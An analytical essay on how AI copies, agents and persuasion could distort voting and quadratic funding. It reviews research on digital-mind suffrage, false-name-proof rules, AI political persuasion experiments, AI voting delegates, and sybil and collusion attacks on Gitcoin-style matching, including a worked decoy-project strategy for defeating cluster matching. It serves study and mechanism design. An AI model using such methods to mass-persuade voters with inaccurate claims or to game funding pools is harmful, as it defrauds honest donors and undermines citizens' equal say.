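AI systems have no right to vote today. Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen if some of them came to deserve one. Because software is easy to copy, a digital population could grow as much in a small part of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. If a country had 100 million human voters and one million digital minds, and the number of digital minds doubled every month, there would be 128 million of them after seven months. Under ordinary democratic principles, they would then control the government, including taxes, benefits and property law, and humans would soon be a small minority.

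*Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, had already asked whether democracy could survive in a world of "ems", human minds running as software that anyone can copy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

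One way to modify equal voting is to make creators share their vote with their copies. If a voter made 100 copies of herself, each of the 101 would have 1/101 of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could duplicate themselves at will, we would surely change the constitution to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Applying the same rule to software would therefore not discriminate against it.

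The rule is harder to defend once the copies have lived separate lives. A copy that left its original twenty years ago may disagree with it about everything, yet would still have 1/101 of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom themselves hold that how a being came into existence should not affect its moral status. In a later paper, they reply that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For instance, copies made through illegal mass-replication might get less political power than similar minds with a different origin, because otherwise people would have a reason to make more of them.

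The alternative is to limit how many minds anyone can create, either by quota or by requiring creators to post a bond that covers each new mind's needs. Such limits would violate the freedom to have children if they were applied to humans. But Shulman and Bostrom suspect we would give up some of that freedom if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

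Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold humans' rights, which would leave equal votes intact. Some people will object to engineering a mind's consent, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. Whoever designs the majority would also decide how it votes, which is a more practical worry. Humans would keep their rights only as long as the designers had done their work well and nobody altered it.

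Lastly, humans could reserve power for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom don't rule this out, but they warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

### Voting rules that ignore extra names

Many online polls have no way to check who is voting, so one person may be able to vote several times. Under a false-name-proof voting rule, nobody gains by doing this, but the rules that meet this condition are nearly useless.

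In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) studied voting rules that may use chance, under which nobody gains by casting extra ballots or by staying at home, and which treat all options alike. He proved that every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if not, a coin toss decides between the two.

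With only two options, the best of these rules chooses the winner by coin toss unless the voters are unanimous. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that this happens even when one option has 100 votes and the other has one. A coin toss would also decide the vote of 550 to 450.

Without randomness, even this much is impossible. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers only the crudest form of cheating, in which a voter casts the same ballot several times. It proves that if voters may rank the options in any order, no rule can combine false-name-proofness with participation (never making a voter worse off for having voted) and neutrality (treating all options alike).

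The proof is simple for a choice between Yes and No. Suppose one more Yes ballot arrives. It can't help the Yes side, or a Yes voter would gain by voting twice, and it can't hurt that side, or a genuine new Yes voter would do better to stay at home. Extra copies of a ballot therefore never change the result, so the rule must treat 550 to 450 exactly as it treats one to one. Swapping the words "Yes" and "No" on both ballots in the one-to-one vote still leaves one ballot for each side, so the winner must stay the same. But a rule that treats the options alike must change the winner when their names are swapped, so no rule can meet both requirements.

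In this theorem, neutrality means treating options equally, whereas Buterin's credible neutrality is about people. The corresponding condition for people is anonymity, meaning that the result must not depend on who cast which ballot. Bonifacio and Fioravanti showed that any false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation is anonymous.

A designer can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by favouring an option instead of a person. For example, a club might change its rules only if every ballot supports the change. Extra ballots don't help supporters, who can't outvote a single No, or opponents, who need only one. But the rule favours the status quo so strongly that one member in a thousand can block any change.

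Wagman and Conitzer looked for a better escape by assuming that extra votes cost something, such as the effort of opening another e-mail account. Let c be the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter, and let option A be ahead. They proved that the most responsive false-name-proof rule chooses A with probability

$$\min\Bigl\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(x_A - x_B)\Bigr\},$$

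where x_A and x_B are the numbers of votes, as long as B has at least one. If A has all the votes, it wins outright. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, which is exactly what it costs, so nobody profits from casting one. As the number of voters grows, results within the range where chance plays a part become rare, and the rule almost always chooses the majority's option.

This works only if each cheater acts alone. Suppose c is 15% and the vote is tied at two each. If A's two supporters agree to cast one extra vote apiece, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 30 points at a cost of 15. To deter groups as well, the rule must respond much less to the size of the lead. The table applies both versions to a vote of 550 to 450.

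| Cost of an extra vote, as a share of the value of winning | A's chance if cheaters act alone | A's chance if the rule must also deter groups |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 53.0% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 0.01% | 51% | 50.0% |

AI makes both columns worse. Automation makes each extra account cheaper, which moves us down the table, and copies that share one goal will split the costs without having to negotiate. A single operator can also resemble a group if the stakes are high enough, because c is the cost relative to the value of winning. For example, the price of 101 accounts is negligible for a company that stands to gain a million dollars from a vote.

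### When better voters make better decisions

A capable voter can do good as well as harm if the question has a right answer, as when a jury decides whether the defendant did it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how majority voting can turn mediocre judges into an excellent court. Suppose N voters, where N is odd, choose between two options. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

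$$P_N = \sum_{i=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i}.$$

*Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, by the philosopher Mulligan, gives figures for voters who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 voters, 84% with 23, and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right. When some are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information about who is more accurate. Mulligan imagines a patient who consults four interns, each with a 60% chance of picking the right treatment, and a specialist with a 75% chance. Following the majority of all five saves the patient 73.4% of the time, less than the 75% from following the specialist alone. The best policy is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her,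 which saves the patient 76.3% of the time.

The general solution is to give each voter a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and choose the option with the greater total weight. This follows from Bayes' rule. If both options start out equally likely to be right, a vote from someone with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of that option by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The interns get a weight of 0.41 each and the specialist 1.10. Someone who is right half the time gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

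An AI that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60, equal to the combined weight of 11.3 people who are each right 60% of the time. Suppose 101 such people have to decide a factual question, and the AI's errors are independent of theirs.

| Who votes | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| 101 people, one vote each | 98% |
| 101 people and 102 identical copies of the AI, one vote each | 99% |
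| 101 people with one vote each and one AI with 11.3 votes | 99.7% |

The copies halve the error rate, but they also make the human votes irrelevant, because 102 identical votes are a majority of 203 even if every person votes the other way. Giving a single AI its proper weight is more accurate still, because the people can overrule it with a majority of at least 57 to 44. Such a majority is much more likely when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Like copies in a prediction market, the 102 copies provide only one independent opinion, but an ordinary vote counts it 102 times.

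If a million people vote independently and each is right 51% of the time, their majority is practically certain to be right, so an AI can add almost nothing. But real voters follow the same news and share many of the same mistakes. If a false story reduces everyone's accuracy to 49%, the majority will almost certainly be wrong, typically by about 20,000 votes. An AI with more votes than that could correct the mistake. Those votes would also let it overturn equally close results that the people had got right.

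Weighting votes properly also requires knowing how accurate each voter is. Mulligan favours a procedure called Q, which estimates this from past votes without any record of which options were right. It starts by treating all voters as equally accurate and works out which option was probably right in each past election. It then re-estimates each voter's accuracy from how often they chose those options, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In Mulligan's simulated example with seven voters, ordinary majority voting got 6 of 11 elections right, while voting with Q's weights got all 11 right.

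Q would fail badly with copies because it relies on independent voters who keep agreeing probably being right. In an electorate of 102 copies and 101 people, copies that always vote together win every election, and Q will rate them as nearly infallible even if they choose at random. Q also requires the authorities to record how everyone voted, so the ballot would no longer be fully secret.

Prediction markets can improve using past outcomes, but after an election nobody learns how the losing candidate would have governed. Mulligan admits he has "no idea" whether weighted voting would produce better results in practice.

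### Accuracy or equal say

Whether the 102 copies improve the vote depends on what voting is for. On the epistemic view of democracy, elections are valuable at least partly because they tend to find good answers. Someone who holds only this view should welcome the copies, because they cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. On the procedural view, a result is just if every adult has a vote, the votes count equally, and nobody interferes with the election. The 101 people in the example still have their ballots, but can no longer affect the result.

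The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. When a town chooses between a swimming pool and a library, it makes no sense to say that a voter is right 99% of the time. Most political questions combine facts with values. Whether a tax cut would raise growth is a question of fact, and how much inequality to accept for that growth is a question of values. A superhuman forecaster has an advantage only on the factual part. Robin Hanson has proposed separating the two, with people voting on goals and prediction markets picking the policies most likely to achieve them.

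In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman tests the two views with a more extreme case, an AI that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. If democracy is only a means to good results, and the AI reliably gets better ones, we have a moral duty to hand it power. Defenders of democracy usually reply that unequal power marks some people as superior to others. Lechterman doubts that this reply applies to a machine, because a machine wouldn't live among us as a member of a privileged class.

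His doubt seems less convincing when somebody owns the AI voters. If a company owns the 102 copies, its directors have gained the power that everyone else lost, and those directors do live among us. The reply from equality therefore still counts against most AI voters that anyone is likely to deploy soon.

Another defence of democracy appeals to self-determination. People who live under laws they had no part in making may feel like strangers in their own society, however good the laws are. Lechterman takes this seriously but doesn't know how much weight to give it. Many people might accept some alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

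### Strategic voting

A superhuman strategist could also do better than other voters by misreporting its preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that designers cannot rule this out in general. If there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and each option can win, then any rule without randomness that never rewards misreporting is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences decide the outcome.

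Computer scientists once hoped that computational complexity would protect elections from manipulation. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick described a voting rule under which working out a successful manipulation is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, and later research found that manipulation is often easy in typical elections, so it offers little protection against a capable AI.

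Even a perfect strategist can do little with one ballot, because a single vote hardly ever decides a large election. Strategy matters more for an AI that controls or advises many voters. An app with no vote of its own could change who wins by telling 100,000 supporters of a small party in which districts to vote for a larger one.

### Influence without a vote

An AI can change an election by persuading voters. To reverse the vote of 550 to 450, it has to persuade 51 people to switch sides, about half the 101 extra names it would otherwise need, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. Identity checks don't prevent this, since every voter is a real person voting once.

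Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

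Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, never more than one point. Telling a model to provide information and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as it could. The March GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

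The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A voter who hears more facts from such a model may therefore be no better informed. Small organisations can also build persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

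Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about six minutes with a chatbot moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100 in the American trials, considerably more than video advertisements usually do. This doesn't mean that 4% of people changed their vote, since most were probably not close to switching.

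Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in a real campaign. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when told to be truthful.

This is new only if a good human campaigner can't do the same. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups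 of human persuaders.

The AI was superhuman in written conversation because of how much it could say in the time available. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two further sessions practising against it. Its advantage might be smaller in a spoken debate, since people can't listen much faster than other people can talk.

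Voters' attention limits how much campaigns can use this advantage. Researchers paid participants to talk, whereas a campaign has to find voters who are willing. Opposing campaigns can use similar systems, and their effects may partly cancel out. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. In the experiments with human experts, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

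Even when every voter has one vote, whoever can talk to a million voters at once has far more influence through persuasion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that voters could have their own AI guardians to help them evaluate what other AIs tell them.

### Delegates with one vote each

A more ambitious idea is to let the voter's own AI cast the vote. Most people don't have time to study every bill, so they elect politicians to do it. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that knows their opinions and votes on every law for them. The citizen could step in at any time. Lechterman describes a similar proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo, in which the bots would also negotiate with each other to write the laws.

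Delegates of this sort use the AI's knowledge without giving it extra weight, so a better delegate may serve its owner better but still has only one vote. The same is true of someone with a thousand copies of their delegate, provided the authorities register exactly one per citizen. If the delegates also bargain, however, a stronger one can give its owner an advantage over other citizens. In Anthropic's experiment with employees' belongings, stronger models got better prices for their owners, and in Hidalgo's parliament they might get better laws for them.

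Companies could try the idea before countries do. Many people own shares through investment funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing what they want. Some funds now let investors choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible took part in a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI learn each investor's views from interviews and earlier choices, then estimate the probability that the investor would support a given proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investment. Since the weights depend on money, an investor would gain nothing by opening a second account.

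They suggest the AI might eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study the question properly. This could improve decisions, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. An investor can easily tell when a delegate has misreported her actual opinion, but it is much harder for her to dispute a claim about what she would think if she knew more.

Mistakes are especially serious when many delegates make the same one. Suppose a million citizens have delegates, and 600,000 of these run on one model that records a No as a Yes for 3% of its users. This moves 18,000 votes from No to Yes and shifts the margin by 36,000 votes, or 3.6 percentage points. If the errors were equally likely in both directions, they would mostly cancel out. Fulay and colleagues also warn that models may predict some groups' opinions less accurately than others', and that people who delegate everything may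 stop paying attention.

Lavi worries that false stories in digital media could mislead many delegates at once, just as they could mislead AI traders. Her greatest worry is that the people able to set up such a system would have to give up their own power to do so, a problem she calls almost paradoxical.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that such systems should not decide anything. They say the public has no single, pre-existing will for a machine to measure, because people form their preferences partly by deciding together. A computed summary can help citizens understand one another and find common ground, but it should guide their decision, not replace it.

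People may be more willing than philosophers to hand over control to AI. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. But these answers are better evidence of what people think of politicians than of whether they would obey an AI's decision they disliked.

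Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested how people react to decisions that go against their stated preferences. They built a system in which an AI interviewed people by voice about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. A display then placed the interviewees along a line by their predicted support for a proposal and let users hear excerpts from their interviews. In the experiment, all 181 online workers faced such decisions. Those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with those people.

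The decisions were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by accepting them, and the AI had no vote. Hearing from other people helped the losers, and those people described real experiences of work and hiring. An AI can explain why its 102 copies voted as they did, but people may find it harder to accept losing to voters who will never have to live on the minimum wage.

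## Quadratic funding: what extra identities do to the matching pool

Quadratic funding divides a pool of money among projects according to the donations they attract. A hundred extra identities can turn $100 in donations into $10,000 for a project, while in an election they would add only a hundred votes.

### Why the rule works for strangers

A public good, such as street lighting or open-source software, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so most of them would rather leave the paying to others. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed to fix this with a rule under which a project receives

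$$F = \Bigl(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Bigr)^2,$$

where cᵢ is the donation of donor i. The donations cover part of this, and a matching pool that a sponsor has filled in advance pays the difference. A single donor who gives $100 attracts no match, because squaring the square root of 100 gives 100 again. Four people who give $25 each bring in $400, and a hundred people who give $1 each bring in $10,000.

Suppose 100 residents want street lighting. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Once the project has F dollars, another dollar is worth 100/F dollars to each resident. Without a matching pool, nobody gives more once the project has $100, because another dollar would be worth less than $1 to its donor. That dollar would still be worth almost $1 to each of the other 99 residents, so the lighting gets far too little money.

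Under quadratic funding, when all 100 residents have given $1, an extra cent from any one of them brings the project about a dollar. Each resident therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only 1 cent to her, which happens when the project has $10,000. The last dollar is then worth $1 to the residents combined, which equals its cost. Buterin and colleagues proved that this equality holds even when donors value a project differently. Their proof assumes that donors are separate people who act independently, care only about their own benefit, and don't consider who pays into the matching pool.

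### One donor, many names

Now let one person split a donation of x dollars equally over k accounts. The project receives

$$\Bigl(k\sqrt{x/k}\Bigr)^2 = kx,$$

so k identities multiply the total by k. If the donor owns the project, she gets her $100 back together with $9,900 of the sponsor's money.

No sponsor has unlimited money, so Buterin and colleagues also describe a version that mixes the rule with ordinary donations:

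$$F = \alpha\Bigl(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Bigr)^2 + (1-\alpha)\sum_i c_i.$$

The sponsor lowers α until the budget covers the payments. With α at 0.1, the paper calculates that someone who poses as 20 people doubles her money, since giving x dollars under each name costs 20x and returns 40x. It concludes that a fraudster needs at least 1/α identities to profit. But this calculation counts only the first term of the formula. The second term returns another 18x, so she nearly triples her money, and even two identities are enough to profit.

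Gitcoin, the crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding most, scales all matches to fit a fixed pool, so any money a fraudster gains comes from other projects. Suppose ten honest projects share a $50,000 pool and each has 100 donors who give $10 apiece, so each project gets a $5,000 match. An attacker enters an eleventh project and gives it $1,000, one dollar from each of 1,000 accounts. The attacker's project gets a match of about $25,100, and the honest projects are left with about $2,490 each, although their donors together gave ten times as much as the attacker.

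Many rounds cap the match for any one project, but an attacker can enter several projects. Even honest donations can draw a match many times their size. In Gitcoin's *The Phantom Menace*, a 2023 round with a $25,000 pool and a $5,000 cap, one project drew a match of $4,999 on 40 donations worth $310. Nothing suggests that those donors were fake, and the project was building a tool to verify unique humans. But a match of about $16 per dollar donated creates a strong incentive to open a second account.

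Changing the formula would not remove the need to know who is donating. When a rule can't tell which accounts belong to the same person, people will split their money across accounts if it pays more for many small donations, and pool their money under one name if it pays more for one large donation. Only a rule that counts total dollars gives them no reason to do either, and it gives the rich influence in proportion to their wealth. In *On Collusion*, Buterin (2019) examined this kind of problem on a Chinese platform that rewarded people with coins for writing posts, and found the platform open to self-voting, plutocracy and bribes. The discussion under his later proposal, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, cites the essay for the conclusion that quadratic markets "have to be identity-based in some form".

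Quadratic voting has the same weakness, because it also takes a square root for each account. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replays past votes in five blockchain organisations, where people vote with tokens. If votes are proportional to tokens, an attacker has to match the honest voters dollar for dollar. Under quadratic voting with no identity checks, spreading the tokens over many wallets cuts the average cost of capturing a vote by a factor of 1,172 to 4,039. At Uniswap, one of the five, the average cost falls to $74,900. The replay doesn't account for honest voters turning out in greater numbers once they notice the attack, but the increase would have to be vast to offset the attacker's savings.

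### What happened at Gitcoin and on Lens

Gitcoin's first quadratic funding rounds, in 2019 and 2020, had essentially no identity checks, according to Owocki's *Identity Infrastructure* (2026). The rounds worked because the pools were too small to be worth attacking.

This changed as the pools grew. In Round 12, in late 2021, Gitcoin's detection system flagged 27.9% of users, who had made 21.7% of the donations. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that fake accounts were 2.6 times as common as in the previous round, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 5.1. In Round 14, the system flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors, or 36%, according to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*. Gitcoin excluded their donations from the matching calculation and estimated that this avoided a "fraud tax" of $879,000.

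The flags came from a statistical model that people checked on random samples, so some honest donors were probably flagged too. Many of the others were farming airdrops rather than seeking matching funds. They donated to look active, hoping that blockchain projects would later give free tokens to active users. Owocki reports that this was the main motive for more than half of the 17,000 donors in a June 2023 round. They broke no rules and gave real money, but the matching funds were allocated as if their donations reflected judgments about the projects.

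In July 2023 a pilot on Lens Protocol, a blockchain-based social network, replaced "likes" with tips and matched the tips from a $10,000 pool. *QuadraticLenster.xyz Launch Wrap-Up*, written just afterwards, counts 581 tips from 181 contributors, worth $4,900. It mentions "some evidence" of an attack with fake accounts and says an investigation was under way. Nearly three years later, Owocki gives a much more dramatic account, in which attacks appeared almost immediately and outpaced the defenders. He also treats the 181 contributors as the genuine ones, whereas the original report gives 181 as the total. Neither source reports how much money the attackers took, so the pilot is weak evidence of anything beyond an attempted attack.

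None of these figures separates AI agents from simple scripts or from people with several accounts, and evidence on automated donors remains thin. Owocki argues that language models are reducing the cost of making convincing fake identities faster than anyone is reducing the cost of detecting them. This is plausible, since a model can write years of believable posts for a thousand profiles, but he offers no measurements.

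### Real people whose agents coordinate

Suppose the identity checks are perfect, so the 100 residents are all real. Each has an AI agent that donates for her, and the agents can make binding agreements. They will notice that if everyone gives more, each extra dollar from the group brings the project $100. The group therefore gains by giving more until the last dollar the project receives is worth 1 cent to all the residents together, rather than 1 cent to each.

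| | Each resident gives | Project receives | Pool pays | Worth of the last dollar to all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching pool | $1 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Pool, residents act separately | $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $1 |
| Pool, agents act together | $100 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 | 1 cent |

Coordination among 100 donors multiplies the project's funding by 100, just as splitting one donation across 100 fake accounts would. Requiring proof that each donor is a unique human doesn't prevent this, because the coordinating donors are all different people.

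Quadratic funding can overfund a project even when the residents aren't greedy. Miller, Weyl and Kanich proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) that this happens as soon as donors care about one another. If each resident values every neighbour's benefit half as much as her own, she will keep giving until the last dollar brings the whole street only about 2 cents of benefit. If the matching pool is fixed, the excess is taken from projects whose supporters are fewer or less attached to each other.

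Gitcoin gives the example of a company that tells four employees to donate to a project that benefits the company. The employees pass checks for fake accounts because each is a unique person, even though they aren't acting independently. Voters can also coordinate under quadratic voting. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each care about one project and have the same budget T. If each spends her whole budget on her favourite project, it gets √T votes. If both split their budgets equally between the two projects, each project gets 2√(T/2) votes, which is 41% more.

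Buterin and colleagues thought that such cartels would usually collapse. In their example, α is 0.1 and 100 members give $1,000 each. The project receives $1 million, and each member gets $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps her $1,000, so she ends up with $801 more than if she had contributed, and the cartel collapses if enough members reason this way.

AI agents could remove that temptation. An agent can promise to donate only if the other 99 do, and then nobody gains by backing out. Buterin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that donors could make their gifts conditional on other people's and leave an automated system to work out the result. They wanted to help honest donors fund projects, such as a bridge, that are useless until they have enough money. The same tool would also hold a cartel together, though copies of one agent with a single goal wouldn't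 need it.

People may also hand over their accounts. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, gave each verified human one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve picture puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could solve them for two accounts. Bots failed the puzzles throughout the study period, which ended in May 2022, before today's models existed. But Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that "puppeteers" had paid real people to pass the test and give up the keys to their accounts, for rewards as low as $2 to $14 per session. By the end of the study period, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin founded Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

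Idena's puppeteers would have profited greatly from quadratic funding if Idena had used it. Someone who controls 1,000 verified accounts can multiply a donation by 1,000 as easily as someone with 1,000 fake ones.

### Discounting pairs of donors

Buterin's repair in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* starts from the observation that the match is a sum over pairs of donors:

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Bigr)^2 - \sum_i c_i = \sum_{i<j} 2\sqrt{c_i c_j}.$$

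A designer can therefore discount each pair separately. Buterin treated donations to the same projects as evidence that two people are already coordinating, and multiplied their part of the match by

$$d_{ij} = \frac{M}{M + T_{ij}}, \qquad T_{ij} = \sum_p \sqrt{c_{ip}\, c_{jp}},$$

where cᵢₚ is what donor i gives to project p, and the sponsor chooses M. The more two people give to the same projects, the smaller the share of their match that the pool pays.

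Across all projects, a pair of accounts can extract at most 2M, however much it donates, so a group of k accounts can take at most k(k − 1)M. The original rule had no such limit, so two rich friends with a fake project could have drained almost the whole pool.

With M at $1, the agents who gave $100 for each of the 100 residents would get about $9,800 from the pool instead of $990,000. But the residents who acted separately and gave $1 each would also get less, $4,950 instead of $9,900. An attacker with 100 fake accounts that give $1 each would get the same $4,950, because the formula treats these accounts the same as honest residents. The limit grows with the square of the number of accounts, so an attacker with 1,000 of them could still extract up to $999,000. The discount requires only the round's donation records, but it isn't useful without identity checks.

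This protection also reduces matching for honest groups. One participant in the discussion asked about people who care about the climate and support every climate project. The reply was that the scheme does penalise strong shared preferences more than the old formula does, but that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they have other ways to cooperate, such as social pressure. That is a good answer for a family or a company, but a poor one for a thousand strangers who have the same rare disease and donate to the same three laboratories.

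Gitcoin adopted the discount. A comparison of its Round 7 results with and without the discount, posted in the same discussion, found that the largest differences affected about 15 of the 99 technology projects that received a match. Percentage changes tended to be biggest where the average donation was large.

*How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) suggests that colluders could also split one project into many small ones and spread their donations so that few accounts overlap. This might hide them from investigators and get round a cap on each project. They would still face the limit of k(k − 1)M, because Buterin's discount adds up what each pair of accounts gives across all projects.

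### Discounting clusters

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, wanted to reward agreement between groups of people instead of between individuals. Under their connection-oriented cluster match, a project receives

$$\sum_i c_i + \sum_{g \ne h} \sqrt{\,\sum_{i \in g} \frac{c_i^{1/\kappa_{ih}}}{n_i} \cdot \sum_{j \in h} \frac{c_j^{1/\kappa_{jg}}}{n_j}\,}.$$

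Here g and h are groups, and nᵢ is the number of groups donor i belongs to. If donor i shares a group with anyone in h, κᵢₕ is 2 and the formula takes an extra square root of her donation. If not, κᵢₕ is 1 and her donation counts in full.

When all the members of a group give more, the match grows only with the square root of their donations. If they quadruple large donations, the match at most roughly doubles, instead of quadrupling as it would under the original rule. But this limit holds only if the operator knows the real groups. It also proved useless in practice, because Gitcoin's donors had so many ties that the rule took the extra square root of nearly every donation. The pool then paid very similar amounts to every project, and project owners and organisers complained that good work no longer stood out.

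The version that Gitcoin went on to use drops the guarantee. It sets the match at

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{h} \sqrt{\,\sum_{i \in g \setminus h} w_{ig}\, c_i \cdot \sum_{j \in h \setminus g} w_{jh}\, c_j\,},$$

where g∖h means the members of g who are not in h, and wᵢg is the donor's weight in group g. Each donor's weights add up to 1. A project earns a match from a pair of groups only if it has supporters who belong to the first and not the second, and others who belong to the second and not the first.

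Only about 20% of donors had public records of the events they had attended or the organisations they had joined, so Gitcoin used donations to identify groups. Each project counts as a group, everyone who gives to it is a member, and a donor's weight in the group is the share of her donations that went to that project.

Under this rule, if 100 fake accounts give only to the attacker's project, they all belong to one group, and the project gets no match because no second group supports it. But 100 honest people who give only to their local library also get nothing from the pool.

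An attacker who understands the formula can do much better. Suppose each of the 100 accounts gives $1 to the attacker's project and $1 to a different one of 100 decoy projects. The accounts then look like a coalition of 100 communities, and the match before scaling is $4,950, half what the original rule would have paid. With only two decoy projects, the match would be $50. A human fraudster might not bother to work out a good pattern of decoys, but a capable AI could do it for thousands of accounts in every round.

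Between late 2023 and 2025, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used this formula, alone or blended with the old one, and distributed about $4 million with it. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds, and all eight thought it distributed money better. One of them pointed out that people who independently reach the same good conclusion now "start getting penalized". Four worried that donors had less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger match. The sample is small, and one of the researchers had worked part-time at Gitcoin, but the managers could have kept the old formula and mostly chose not to.

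Gitcoin is closing the grants programme that ran these rounds, after distributing more than $60 million. MathildaDV (2026), in *Gitcoin DAO*, attributes the decision to a new focus on AI's effect on people's livelihoods, not to fraud. Gitcoin's target for the replacement is a 1:1 capital match. If this means that sponsors add a dollar for every dollar donated, donors would gain nothing by splitting a donation across identities, but projects with many small supporters would lose their advantage.

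### Could AI improve the matching?

Six of the eight managers complained that the original rule had turned rounds into popularity contests. Donors don't have time to read every proposal, so they support the projects they have heard of. Gitcoin approved 470 projects for a single set of rounds in 2023, far more than someone giving $10 will read about. An AI adviser could read them all, check whether past recipients had delivered what they promised, and point each donor to work she would value.

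Problems arise when many donors use the same adviser. Suppose 1,000 people give $1 each and two projects are equally good. If the donors divide evenly, each project gets half the money. If the adviser slightly prefers one project and the donors divide 600 to 400, the formula gives that project $360,000 and the other $160,000 before scaling. A 60% share of donors becomes a 69% share of the money. If all 1,000 follow the adviser, the second project gets nothing. A shared mistake therefore misdirects more money than it would in an ordinary vote on how to divide a budget. Cluster matching would weaken the effect, but it would also discount donors who agree because the adviser is right.

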